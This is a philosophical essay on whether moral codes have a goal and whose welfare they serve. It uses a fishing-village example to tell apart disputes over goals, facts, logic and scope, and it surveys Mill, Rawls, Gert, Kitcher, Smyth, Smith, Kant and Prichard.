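# The Goal of a Moral Code: Whose Welfare Morality Serves, and How Disputes About Its Goal Differ From Disputes About Its Logic

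## What a moral code is and what people can disagree about in one

A moral code is a set of rules, ideals and virtues by which a person or group judges conduct right or wrong. Examples include the ethics of a religious community and the principles one person tries to live by. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether a moral code must have a goal and, if so, whose welfare it should serve: the individual's, a society's, humanity's, or that of all living things. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one living it. Two people whose codes have different goals can both reason well and still reach opposite verdicts on the same act, and neither can correct the other by pointing to an error in logic.

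### Two senses of "morality"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two senses of "morality." In the descriptive sense, it means a code that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts as a guide to their own behavior. In the normative sense, it means the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. An anthropologist reporting on the morality of the ancient Greeks uses the descriptive sense. Someone who says that slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it uses the normative sense. The encyclopedia compares these senses to two ways of thinking about food. Food could be whatever people regard as food, which includes some things nobody can digest, or whatever they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed.

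As an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, an outsider can accept a description of a group's morality without drawing any conclusion about how to behave. But accepting an account of morality in the normative sense means regarding some conduct as immoral, perhaps including conduct one finds tempting.

A society's actual moral code can differ from the normative code, so people can criticize the code they grew up with. Perhaps no society has ever endorsed the normative code, and a philosopher who believes in one can hold that every actual code is defective to some degree. Frankena's *Ethics* (1973) gives clear examples of prevailing rules that once permitted slavery and racial discrimination. Ethical relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz disagree, because they think the only moralities are the codes of actual societies and individuals.

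Societies also have codes of conduct that are not moral codes. Law has written rules, penalties and officials to apply them. A religion guides conduct but also tells of past events, usually involving supernatural beings, that explain or justify its demands. According to Frankena, no legislature can create or repeal a moral rule, and the sanctions behind morality are praise and blame rather than force. Prudence also differs from morality because it concerns only a person's own interests and desires. Frankena holds that individuals can have their own moral codes, as long as they think that others should adopt at least the basic principles too.

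### The parts of a code

Imagine a village on a lake where every family fishes. A long-standing custom limits how much each family may catch in a day. No written law backs the limit, but villagers think less of anyone who exceeds it. The code behind this custom has five parts.

| Part | What it is | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | What the code should achieve or protect for its own sake, not as a means to something else | That the beneficiaries live well |
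| Beneficiaries | Anyone or anything whose welfare counts for its own sake in the goal | The families of the village |
| Factual beliefs | What the holders of the code take to be true about the world | The stock of fish is falling, and families will overfish unless something restrains them |
| Rules | General standards of conduct | No family may exceed the daily limit |
| Verdicts | Judgments on particular acts or people | The family that landed a second boatload yesterday did wrong |

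The beneficiaries of a moral code need not be the people its rules bind. A newborn cannot obey or break the catch limit, but the newborn's welfare may be part of the reason for having one. Many philosophers hold that morality protects more beings than it binds.

Frankena uses a case from Plato's *Crito* to show how the lower parts fit together. Socrates, awaiting execution after an unjust trial, has a chance to escape from prison. One of his arguments against escaping starts from the rule that people ought to keep their agreements. It adds the factual claim that by living in Athens when he could have left, he tacitly agreed to obey its laws, and escaping would break that agreement. The verdict is that he ought not to escape. A critic could accept every step and still ask why anyone should keep agreements. Frankena imagines Socrates replying that the general welfare requires it, and the critic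 then questioning that principle too. Such questions lead from the verdict up toward the code's final goal, if it has one.

Some philosophers deny that a moral code needs a goal. They hold that certain rules bind people whatever purpose the rules serve, or that judgments about particular cases come first and general rules only summarize them. The five-part scheme fits the village as described and helps identify which part of a code a dispute is about, but it does not settle whether all moral codes have these five parts.

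### Four disputes over one rule

Suppose some villagers want to change the limit, and the village meets to argue about it.

One man defends the limit for the sake of the families who live on the shore now. A woman wants a stricter one because she also counts the people who will live there in a hundred years. Her neighbor thinks the fish and the herons matter apart from their use to the village. These three could agree on every fact about the lake and still disagree about the code's goal, meaning what it should aim at or for whom. The philosopher Gert (2010), in *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, finds the same kind of dispute in arguments about abortion and the treatment of animals, where people differ over which beings the moral rules protect and how fully. He observes that most people think causing an animal pain needs some justification, but accept weaker reasons for it than they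 would for causing a person pain.

People who agree about the beneficiaries may still rank the parts of their welfare differently. Gert's example is a highway speed limit of 100, 110 or 120 kilometers per hour, where each increase gives millions of drivers a little more freedom but causes some deaths. If each increase caused 10,000 deaths a year, he thinks, all informed and rational people would choose the lowest limit. At some smaller number they would begin to disagree, and more information would not resolve the disagreement. Two villagers likewise disagree about the goal if one prizes the freedom to fish at will and the other a secure supply of food, because they differ over how much each should count in what the village aims at.

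Other villagers share a goal but disagree about the state of the lake. One says the small catches prove that the stock is falling. Another says the fish have moved to deeper water after a cold spring. A count of the fish, or another season, might settle the matter. Gert believes that disputes about facts cause more moral disagreement than everything else combined. He cites the experience of people on hospital ethics committees, where he says factual disputes, including those about a patient's prognosis, cause almost all the disagreement, but he gives no figures. Frankena likewise blamed much of the debate over drugs, pollution and war on ignorance of the relevant facts.

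Some factual questions are hard to settle with evidence, however. One example is whether other families will invent illnesses if the village openly excuses a family with a sick child from the limit. Gert treats such predictions as a separate source of disagreement, because people tend to base them on a general view of human nature and observation can seldom prove either side wrong.

A disagreement about the logic of a code is a dispute over which rules or verdicts follow from a goal and facts that both sides accept. Suppose everyone in the village agrees that the lake should feed all its families indefinitely, that the stock is falling because of overfishing, and that the number of families is growing. One villager concludes that a fixed limit for each family will keep the total catch within what the lake can replace. This doesn't follow, because with enough new families the total can rise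 past any level even if every family obeys the limit. A neighbor can point out this error in reasoning without discussing what the village should value. Gert's list omits such errors because he set out to explain disagreements that nobody can resolve.

The last dispute is about whether the rule covers a case, such as whether eels count toward the catch, or whether two married brothers who share a house are one family or two. Frankena notes that everyday rules against lying and killing do not define either term, and that people allow for white lies and war without having carefully built these exceptions into the rules. Gert asks whether wearing a wig counts as deception and when ending life-preserving treatment counts as killing. Sometimes a settled convention answers the question. Where there is none, people often look to the rule's purpose, and a disagreement about a word can then become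 a disagreement about the goal. A villager who thinks the limit protects the fish will care about the brothers' total catch, while one who thinks it gives every household a fair share will care how many people the brothers have to feed.

### Valid and sound arguments

Logicians distinguish errors in an argument's reasoning from errors in its premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. For example, this argument is valid even though its premises and conclusion are false: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

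A villager from one of the founding families might argue as follows:

1. The village ought to adopt whichever rule does most for the welfare of the founding families.
2. A rule barring newcomers from the lake would do most for the welfare of the founding families.
3. Therefore, the village ought to adopt a rule barring newcomers from the lake.

This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. But a valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only when every premise is true. If the first premise is false, because the welfare of the other families counts too, the argument gives its conclusion no support, however careful the later steps are.

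A bad premise does not make the conclusion false. Refuting the founding families' argument removes one reason for their rule, but the village might have another good reason to bar the newcomers, for instance if the newcomers fished with poison.

Anyone who accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. If the newcomer grants the second premise, a claim about consequences, the dispute is entirely about the first, which concerns the beneficiaries. However, a sound argument needs true premises, and some philosophers doubt that a statement of a final goal can be true or false in the way that a statement about fish can.

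### Why a code's rules do not reveal its goal

A catch limit restricts fishing, but this doesn't prove that it exists to conserve fish. That conclusion would rest on an invalid argument: rules that aim to conserve fish restrict fishing; this rule restricts fishing; therefore this rule aims to conserve fish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same invalid form with the argument that all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball.

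The same goal can lead to different rules in different circumstances. If two villages both want to feed their families for generations, one may limit each day's catch and the other may close its lake while the fish spawn. The Scottish philosopher Hume made a much broader claim about whole nations in *A Dialogue* (1751). His narrator compares their customs to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountain and are pulled by the same gravity, but flow in opposite directions because the ground slopes differently. Ancient Athenians sometimes left newborn children to die, which horrified Hume's contemporaries. According to Hume, an Athenian parent would have said that he did it because he loved the child and thought the poverty it would inherit was a greater evil than death. On this reading, Athenian and modern parents share a concern for their children but hold different beliefs about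 poverty and death.

Hume's examples do not all fit his claim. He explains the French tolerance of adultery by saying that the French chose to give up some domestic pleasures for sociable ones. That is a difference in how a nation ranks two goods, and its circumstances do not explain it.

People with different goals can also agree on a rule. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* retells a story that Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, told about the drafting of the United Nations' declaration of human rights. Someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had endorsed the same list of rights. The supporters replied that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why."

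Scholars disagree, for example, about the original purpose of fishing rules in Oceania. Johannes (1978) argued that the peoples of Oceania, who depended on limited fisheries for about 90 percent of their animal protein, knew that they could exhaust them and devised rules centuries ago to prevent it. In *Tenure and taboos*, Foale, Cohen and colleagues (2011) disputed this for Melanesia, the western part of the region. They found that before colonization most of the western Pacific had too few people to put serious pressure on the fish, and concluded that fishing taboos there served mainly to manage relations between social groups. They conceded that Johannes's account is hard to disprove for some of the more crowded islands of Polynesia and Micronesia. According to *Fishing taboos*, community projects have more recently revived the old closures to manage fish stocks. Similar rules therefore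 now serve a purpose that Foale and colleagues deny they originally had in Melanesia.

The evidence about population is useful because it concerns more than the wording of the rules. If people kept a taboo where the fish were in no danger, conservation is a poor explanation for it. The same test works in the imaginary village. If the lake filled with fish again, villagers who cared only about the stock would have no reason to keep the limit, but those who valued it for keeping the peace between families might still want it.

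Even if the villagers knew their code's goal, they would still face questions that moral philosophers disagree about. Does a set of rules need a particular goal to count as a morality? Whose welfare should the goal include, and how would the verdicts change if it included later generations or the fish? If the village's code contains no contradictions, is that any evidence that it is right? Can a final goal be mistaken if there is no further goal to judge it by? If one villager calls a catch "wrong" and another, with a different goal, calls it "not wrong", do they contradict each other, or do they mean different things by "wrong"? And how often are real moral disputes about goals rather than facts or reasoning?

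## The view that morality is defined by its goal

Many philosophers think of morality much as we think of a knife, which is a tool for cutting and is good if it cuts well. They hold that a set of rules counts as a moral code because of what it is for, and that its rules are correct if they serve that purpose. The first claim, about which codes are moral codes, is separate from the second, about which rules are right.

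### Rules and the ends they serve

The classic argument comes from the English philosopher Mill, in *Utilitarianism*. He wrote that people act for the sake of some end, so it seems natural that rules of action take their "whole character and colour" from the end they serve. He contrasted morals with sciences such as algebra, which is reliable even though its first principles are obscure, because its detailed results do not depend on them. He saw morals, like lawmaking, as a practical art, in which people need to know first what they are trying to achieve.

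Mill thought the goal of morality was happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. His argument about rules does not depend on that choice, and it is most persuasive where two rules conflict. Suppose the fishing village has one rule limiting each day's catch and another requiring families to feed a sick neighbor, and one family can feed its neighbor only by exceeding the limit. The rules don't settle which should give way, but their purpose might. Mill complained that philosophers who regard moral principles as self-evident seldom even list them, though he thought they should provide either one fundamental principle or an order of precedence among several. He also believed that whatever consistency people's moral beliefs had came mostly from a tacit concern for happiness, but he offered little evidence.

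Mill did not claim to prove, in the ordinary sense, that happiness is the right end. A doctor can show that medicine is good because it leads to health, but cannot show in the same way that health is good. He thought that people could still have rational grounds for accepting or rejecting an ultimate end.

People who judge one another seldom mention a final goal. A villager who blames the family with the second boatload will say that they broke the limit, and probably won't mention the general happiness. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, offered a way to reconcile this with Mill's view by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying a particular act that falls under it. If a boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday, the father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all,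 the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. Similarly, a judge looks back to what the accused did, while a legislator looks ahead to what the law will do for society. A goal can therefore justify a whole system of rules even if nobody who applies the rules mentions it.

Rawls used the distinction to answer a standard complaint about utilitarians, who judge acts or rules by how much they contribute to the general welfare. The philosopher E. F. Carritt had argued that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if this would deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do it. He imagined an institution, "telishment," whose officials may frame an innocent person during a crime wave whenever they think it would benefit society. It is hard to see who could check these officials, and citizens would never know whether a convict was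 guilty or whether they might be framed next. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian was very unlikely to find such an institution justified. His reply rests on a prediction about how telishment would work, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks framing the innocent would be wrong even if it worked well.

The later part of Rawls's paper goes further and compares promising to playing a game. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, a baseball player who wonders whether he might have a fourth strike is probably just asking what the rules are. If he thinks three strikes are too few, he has to argue for changing the game. The comparison fits acts that exist only because a practice does, such as striking out or promising, but it fits fishing and killing less well because people can do both without any rules. A family can understand what fishing is and still wonder whether to exceed the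 catch limit once to feed a sick neighbor.

### Which goal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if morality were simply whatever code all rational people would accept, a code of prudence might also qualify. Some further feature must distinguish the two, and a social goal is a natural candidate. Stephen Toulmin (1950) took morality's goal to be the harmony of society, and Kurt Baier (1958) took it to be the good of everyone alike. G. J. Warnock argued in *The Object of Morality* (1971) that human affairs tend to go badly, largely because people's sympathies are limited, and that the object of morality is to counteract this. Bernard Gert took the goal to be lessening harm.

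These goals overlap, but they do not always support the same rule. Suppose the village could end years of quarreling by barring one small, unpopular family from the best fishing grounds, and the family would quietly put up with it. If the goal is harmony, meaning the absence of open conflict, that is a reason for the ban. Baier's goal counts against the ban because it is bad for one family. On Warnock's view, morality exists to correct indifference like the villagers' toward that family. On Gert's view, the ban causes harm and needs a strong justification. A defender of Toulmin could say that real harmony leaves nobody out, but would then also need a view about what the village owes each family.

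Gert's goal looks narrower than the utilitarian aim of producing the greatest good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the difference as small, because the clearest moral rules forbid killing, causing pain, deceiving and breaking promises, and even the precept to help the needy is mostly about relieving harm. The same entry reports that every society's morality includes some concern for limiting harm to at least some people, while purity, authority and loyalty do not appear in all of them. If that is right, lessening harm is the best candidate for a goal that all moral codes share. It would also fit Philippa Foot's argument against R. M. Hare that people cannot morally disapprove of just anything. But a concern for "at least some people" leaves almost entirely open who those people are.

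### Gert's account

Gert defines morality as an informal public system whose goal is to lessen harm, and which all rational people would, under certain conditions, put forward as a guide for every moral agent.

A system is public, in Gert's sense, if everyone it applies to can know what it requires and it would not be irrational for any of them to follow it. Most games come close to this. A public system is informal if it has no authoritative judges and no procedure that settles every dispute. Professional basketball is a formal system because referees decide what counts as a foul, while players in a pickup game have to work it out among themselves. Morality resembles the pickup game, but a rational person cannot quit morality.

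Gert held that all rational people would put forward the same code if they sought agreement with all other rational people and relied only on beliefs that all rational people share, such as the belief that everyone, themselves included, can make mistakes and suffer harm. The second condition excludes religious and scientific beliefs, because some rational people do not hold them. A villager who thinks a spirit owns the lake could not build that belief into the code, and a biologist could not build in a theory of how fish breed. The biologist's theory would still matter later, when people worked out which acts do harm.

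People in this position would plausibly arrive at Gert's goal. They know too little about one another's religions or ambitions to find common ground there, but they know that all of them are vulnerable. They would want rules against killing and deceiving, but they might not agree on which goods to promote. Gert therefore held that morality requires people to avoid causing harm without justification, but only encourages them to be charitable.

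A rational person can recommend a moral code to everyone and still be tempted to break it. Gert thought that moral conduct is always rationally permissible but not always rationally required. On one conception of rationality that fits this view, an act is irrational only if it harms the agent without a compensating benefit to the agent or someone else. By that standard, a woman who gives up her catch for a stranger acts rationally, and a woman who keeps hers may too.

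Much of the impartiality in Gert's account comes from the two conditions. Without the requirement to seek agreement, a rational person with enough power might propose a code that favored the powerful. Gert defended the limit on beliefs by arguing that a guide for all rational people cannot rest on beliefs that some of them reject. That is a good reason for anyone who wants a universal guide, but less of one for a believer who thinks that God's commands come first and that other people are mistaken about them. Gert accepted that even with both conditions, some questions, such as how far morality protects a fetus, have no single correct answer.

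### Morality as a social technology

Gert's definition needs no history, but the philosopher of science Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, begins with the social life of apes. He calls an animal a psychological altruist if it adjusts its wishes, emotions or intentions to fit those it perceives in others, without expecting to benefit later. Chimpanzees and bonobos could not live in groups of mixed age and sex without some such altruism, and he thinks the same was true of our hominid ancestors. But their altruism extends only to some companions, and it often gives way when a tempting reward appears. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when a member of the group does not respond to what another plainly wants. These failures lead to conflict, and making peace takes time. According to a passage from Kitcher's book quoted in Adams's (2012) *Genealogies of Ethics*, some primate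 troops spend three to six hours a day grooming one another when tensions are high.

In Kitcher's history, people eventually found a better remedy by learning to restrain themselves before they caused trouble. At first they did so because they feared the consequences, but groups later found ways to add other motives, such as awe of unseen spirits, pride and solidarity. He thinks small bands discussed their rules, as some hunter-gatherers still do, and that the earliest rules required people to share scarce resources and not to start violence. Kitcher therefore describes ethics as a social technology. Its original function, the problem-solving effect that explains why people began it, was to remedy altruism failures.

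He claims evidence from archaeology, anthropology and the study of primates for some of these steps, but for others he offers only a story of how the change could have happened without divine revelation. In one such story, a band that wanted to trade with the people across the river would have had to give them some of the protections it gave its own members, and bands that did so would have prospered.

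O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues, in *Deus Ex Machina*, doubt that the rules came from discussion. Models in evolutionary game theory show that people can develop regular patterns of behavior through repeated dealings, without agreeing on a rule. They also think Kitcher describes morality's original function too narrowly, since people can cooperate to everyone's advantage while each pursues their own interests. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, answers that the models explain coordinated behavior, whereas he wants to explain how people came to reflect on their conduct and judge it by explicit rules. On the function, he argues that when coordination breaks down, the underlying cause is usually that someone did not respond to others. This makes "altruism failure" a very broad term. O'Connor and colleagues point out that in one passage he even applies it to people who neglect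 their own talents.

Technologies acquire new functions as people use them. Kitcher gives the example of transport, which originally served to get people to more places, faster and more easily. Motor vehicles did that, but they also created a need for roads, signals, driver training and insurance. In the same way, he suggests, rules about sharing made it desirable to have more to share. This led people to divide their work, and the new roles called for qualities such as industry and courage. People came to want more from life than food and safety, and ethics acquired the derived function of expanding the range of worthwhile human lives.

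### Woolman and progress without prior truth

Kitcher rejects the natural view that moral progress consists in discovering moral truths. His main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did it, but wrote in his journal that he felt "afflicted in his mind." Over the following weeks and months he reflected, talked with other Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery. He then spent most of his adult life campaigning against it.

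Kitcher compares this with discoveries in science. Röntgen discovered X-rays when he saw a screen fluoresce, and Mendel discovered hereditary factors by crossing pea plants and counting the results. In both cases, the thing discovered helps explain why the discoverer changed his mind. Kitcher finds nothing similar in Woolman's journal, which records no sudden insight and contains no vivid portrait of any enslaved person. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries acted much as he did and felt no unease. Woolman knew this, so he could not simply assume that his own feeling was correct. According to Kitcher, Woolman restarted a conversation about how people should live together, and that conversation eventually led people to recognize that ignoring the desires of enslaved people was an altruism failure.

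Kitcher concludes that moral truth should be defined in terms of progress. A change in ethics is progressive if it helps ethics fulfill its functions better, just as engineers can improve an engine without having a perfect one to copy. The statement "slavery is wrong" is true if people adopt a rule against slavery in a progressive change and would keep that rule through an indefinite series of further progressive changes.

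Kitcher illustrates this definition with honesty. As long as people live together and depend on one another for information, truthful testimony will tend to help them get what they want, and lying will tend to be an altruism failure. Progressive changes would therefore keep something like the rule against lying. He accepts that this assumes certain facts about human life, and that completely self-sufficient angels would not need ethics.

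The Woolman case supports part of this argument by showing that at least one important reformer relied heavily on debate and did not describe his change of mind as a discovery. But a single journal is weak evidence about how people acquire moral knowledge, because people often cannot say what changed their minds. The case is even weaker evidence about what made the change an improvement. Many of Woolman's opponents denied that an enslaved person's desires needed any response. In Kitcher's terms, they denied that there was an altruism failure to remedy. Appealing to the original function of ethics settles that dispute only if the enslaved were among the people whose desires counted.

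### Conflict between functions

Measuring progress is straightforward when a change improves one function and harms none, but Kitcher admits that changes often improve one function and harm another. Faster travel, for example, can be less safe. In ethics, the original function favored equal attention to every member of the band, but the derived function of expanding human possibilities tends to create inequality, because it encourages societies to help the talented flourish. Kitcher says that people have to decide together how to weigh the gains and losses, rather than counting a change as progress only if no function suffers, or whenever some function improves. If people never agree, some moral questions may have no true answer.

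Kitcher proposes giving the original function priority again, now for the whole human species, so that everyone has a serious and equal opportunity for a worthwhile life. He argues that this ideal fits with his method for reaching decisions, a conversation in which each person takes account of everyone else's wishes. Someone who wants ethics to serve only a privileged few would need a different method, and Kitcher thinks it would be very hard to find one that continued anything recognizable as ethics.

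O'Connor and colleagues object that many simple and harsh codes are coherent too, and few people would want to live under them. It is also unclear why ethics should keep serving a function just because it once did. In their view, people regard the end of slavery as progress because it agrees with values they already hold, and they would still regard it as progress if it had made their ethics less coherent. Kitcher replies that he never meant to derive values from history alone. People already have moral commitments, and he is comparing ways to go on from there. This is a fair answer to the charge that he tries to derive an "ought" from an "is," but it also means that when functions conflict, people's existing commitments settle much of what the original function seemed to settle.

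Adams raises a different worry by asking whether a world in which people had prevented every altruism failure would be "a great joy and happiness," a question Mill once asked himself about his own aims. He suspects it would not, because preventing failures leaves open what is worth doing for its own sake. He also thinks the function of ethics has changed a good deal since it began. Kitcher says he would rejoice at a world without altruism failures, and adds that ethics keeps acquiring new functions, so people's ideas of a good life are never complete.

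### Failed moralities and diseased hearts

Kitcher is one of many writers who explain morality by its contribution to social life. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that moral systems suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible. Joshua Greene says that morality allows otherwise selfish individuals to enjoy the benefits of cooperation. Oliver Scott Curry, who looked for cooperative rules in 60 societies, takes a similar view. If these writers are defining morality, their definitions face two kinds of counterexample.

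Some moralities do not perform the function that these writers attribute to morality. A code of honor might require families to avenge every insult, and so keep a society feuding for generations. The society's members would still regard the code as their morality, and so would a visiting anthropologist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that writers who define actual moral codes by their function often describe what they think a good code would do.

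The same entry offers them a reply. A human heart may fail to pump blood properly, but it is still a heart, and pumping is still its function. A moral code that causes feuds could likewise be a defective member of a kind that has a function. This reply also preserves the most attractive feature of the goal-based view, because it explains how a code can be both a genuine morality and a bad one.

It does not help with the opposite problem, which is that many things that are not moral codes also make social life easier, such as traffic signals, a common calendar and contract law. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that this function cannot be what makes a judgment moral, because too many judgments that plainly aren't moral also serve it. Similarly, a mechanical pump can keep a patient's blood moving without being a heart. Even if every morality has a certain function, something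 else must distinguish morality from other things that serve the same function. This might be how morality works, for instance through guilt and blame, or the kind of reasons people give for its rules.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that it requires evidence about why people have moral codes. Biologists know that animals have hearts because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood survived, so they can say that a diseased heart is supposed to pump blood. Saying that a defective moral code is supposed to serve some goal requires similar evidence.

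### From origin to present function

Smyth (2016), in *The function of morality*, examines whether the evolutionary history of morality provides that evidence. He distinguishes three meanings of "function": the effect something typically has, the effect that explains why it arose or persists, and the effect it is supposed to have. Philosophers often treat how morality arose as evidence of what it does now. Smyth argues that this inference is sound only if the conditions that once made the effect possible, and that explain why morality arose, still hold, a requirement he calls continuity.

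His main example is the polar bear. Its white fur provides camouflage only because its surroundings are white. Brown bears moved north, and in the Arctic the whiter ones left more offspring. Because the Arctic is still white, this history is good evidence that the fur serves as camouflage today. But if someone moved a population of polar bears to the green forest of the Amazon, and their descendants were still white after a thousand generations, something other than camouflage must have kept them white.

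Smyth thinks the human case resembles that of the bears in the Amazon. According to standard accounts, morality evolved in bands of about 50 to 150 people who met face to face, often faced scarcity, and could not survive much cheating. Size matters because people have more reason to cooperate with those they expect to meet again. Suppose that cheating a partner brings two extra fish today but ends a partnership worth one fish at every later meeting. If the chance of another meeting after each encounter is *w*, the expected number of later meetings is *w*/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings more fish overall only if this number is below 2, so *w* must be below two-thirds. In a small band that seldom splits up, *w* is close to 1. According to Smyth, Robert Axelrod's well-known models of cooperation require a chance of at least 0.5, and as much as 0.994 for some results. In a mobile society of millions,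 people often deal with strangers they will never meet again.

Smyth estimates that the average European has about 50 times the resources of their ancient ancestors, and he argues that modern economies can benefit from some kinds of selfishness. Police and courts now punish many of the people who once would have faced only their neighbors' anger. So even if morality arose to keep the peace, and societies are now fairly peaceful, something else may be keeping them that way.

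An obvious reply is that the conditions have not changed at a general level, since people still live together and need to get along. Smyth answers that any description of the ancient conditions broad enough to fit the present is too broad to explain why morality evolved, and that a description precise enough to explain it no longer fits.

Smyth also considers whether morality has acquired a different function. He cites Timothy Ryan's finding that American politicians who reject compromise in the language of right and wrong are more likely to win elections. If so, moral language may persist in politics partly because it divides people. Smyth does not commit to this explanation. Melanesian fishing taboos, which communities now use to manage fish stocks, may be another case of old rules with a new purpose.

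Smyth objects that morality's distant origins are weak evidence that it promotes cooperation today, though he does not claim that it has stopped doing so. Recent history and studies of what moral rules now do would be better evidence. The objection therefore does little to weaken Kitcher's argument about honesty, which depends mainly on people's present need for reliable information. It does not apply to Mill or Gert, because neither inferred the goal of morality from its prehistory. It is more serious for Kitcher's proposal to give the original function priority, since he defends this partly by comparing modern conflicts with those of the earliest human groups.

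### Function without Kitcher's account of truth

Smith argues in *Function and Truth in Ethics* that even if Kitcher is right about the function of ethics, this would not settle which moral statements are true. On Kitcher's account, ethics arose because altruism failures disrupted cooperation. Smith therefore first restates its function more exactly: it must be to remedy the altruism failures that interfere with cooperation, since not all of them do.

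Kitcher regards it as progress when people come to believe that relieving pain is good wherever it occurs. But Smith argues that this belief is false on Kitcher's definition of truth, because people ignore enormous amounts of animal pain and still cooperate perfectly well. On that definition, the true belief would be that relieving pain is good to the extent that ignoring it would interfere with cooperation.

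Smith makes the same argument about women. Men who held most of the power might have conceded only as much equality as they needed to keep women's cooperation. This arrangement could be stable. A widespread belief in full equality might even help stabilize it, if women trusted men to make changes that men never made. By Kitcher's definition, it would then be true only that women are men's equals as far as cooperation requires. Smith thinks, plausibly, that this is the wrong result. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who says that Kitcher explains what caused people to believe in women's equality when he should be asking what justifies the belief.

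Kitcher had already answered a related criticism from Allen Buchanan, who asked whether morality's aim was to remedy altruism failures or only to avoid their social costs. Kitcher replies that social tension is a symptom of limited human altruism, as pain is a symptom of infection, and that the remedy has to deal with the underlying limits. In a Paleolithic band, he says, people could not have remedied them without attending to every member's wishes, because they all needed one another. That may be true of a small band, but in a large society a powerful group may be able to cooperate among themselves while ignoring people they do not need. The reply therefore depends on conditions that Smyth thinks have disappeared. Kitcher answers that people's actions now affect others all over the world, which calls for wider concern, but a powerful group can affect people it does not need.

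Smith thinks someone could accept Kitcher's view of morality's function but hold a different account of moral truth. One option is non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes, such as the endorsement of a norm. A non-cognitivist can endorse full equality for women even if it would make cooperation harder. Kitcher objects that non-cognitivists cannot say what makes later attitudes better than earlier ones. Smith replies that they can judge this by their own moral standards, without using stable cooperation as the test.

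Smith himself prefers an account in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, who derived morality from what reason requires of any agent. Smith's argument starts from what an agent is:

1. The function of an agent is to realize its desires.
2. An ideal agent would therefore be fully able to find out what the world is like and to realize its desires in it, whatever they were.
3. These abilities can conflict, for instance if an agent wants to believe something whether or not it is true. To prevent such conflicts, an ideal agent would have a dominant desire not to interfere with its own use of these abilities, now or later, and would want to help preserve them.
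4. An ideal agent could not consistently limit these desires to itself, so it would want to help all agents and to interfere with none.
5. What people have reason to do depends on what their ideal counterparts would want them to do.

If all five premises are true, everyone has a dominant reason to help others and not to interfere with them. The fourth premise moves from self-interest to morality, and an egoist will resist it. Smith defends the premises in other works and accepts that one or more may be false. He also begins with a function, but that of an agent rather than that of ethics in human history. If the premises hold, members of a scheme of cooperation that leaves some people without help would have good reason to replace it, even though it may last indefinitely.

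## The view that morality has no defining goal

Smith's ideal agent draws partly on Kant, but Kant did not derive duties from a function or a goal. He belongs to a tradition that rejects Mill's claim that rules take their character from the end they serve. In this tradition, a duty such as keeping a promise is not a means to anything. Other philosophers think a judgment counts as moral because of its logical form, whatever it recommends. Both groups have to answer the suspicion that every moral code has a goal, even if it is hard to find.

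### Duties that are not means

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, argued that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and self-control are usually good, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will is good because of the way it wills, and would "shine like a jewel" even if bad luck kept it from achieving anything. *The Good Will* explains that, for Kant, a good will still aims at good ends, though it often fails to reach them. Suppose a woman has promised to bring medicine across a lake and a storm sinks her boat. She aimed to deliver the medicine, and her will is no worse because she failed.

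Kant supported this view with an argument about what reason is for. He thought that instinct would make people happy more reliably than reason could, so reason must have a different purpose, which is to produce a good will. The argument assumes that every natural capacity serves the end it suits best, and few biologists would now accept that. Kant also argued that morality cannot be founded on happiness because "you ought not to lie" binds every rational being, human or not, and so cannot depend on what human beings happen to want. He called persons ends in themselves, but he meant that others must respect them, not that anyone should bring about as many of them as possible.

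Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, went further and argued that people should stop asking for proof that they ought to do their duty. He imagined a thoughtful man who notices that his duties often require him to give up things he wants, and asks why he should do them. Philosophers had answered this question in two ways.

One answer to why a person should do his duty is that it will make him happier. Prichard found this answer in Plato and Mill, among others. But if a villager learns that keeping his promises will make him rich, this only makes him want to keep them and doesn't show him that he ought to.

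The other answer is that he ought to do his duty because something about the act is good. Prichard replied that if the good thing is a result of the act, the argument needs a further premise, that whatever is good ought to exist. He thought this premise was false, because only actions can be what somebody ought to do. He also argued from experience that people who believe they ought to pay a debt do not believe it because the creditor will be more comfortable, and that acting justly between two people sometimes does less good than acting unjustly. Saying that the act is good in itself does not help either, Prichard thought, because an act's goodness depends on its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the duty must already exist, and if the motive is something else, such as affection, it does not create a duty.

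Prichard thought that people recognize an obligation directly once they understand the situation, much as they see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. For example, a man may wonder why he should give his neighbor a present until he remembers that the neighbor once did him a kindness. He then needs no further proof that he has an obligation. Prichard also held that someone who acts from a sense of duty has a motive but no purpose.

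Prichard knew that some people deny obligations that others find obvious, and he attributed this to thoughtlessness or a lack of moral development. That explanation is of little use when two thoughtful people still disagree, because each can attribute the other's view to these failings.

### A promise worth slightly less than its breach

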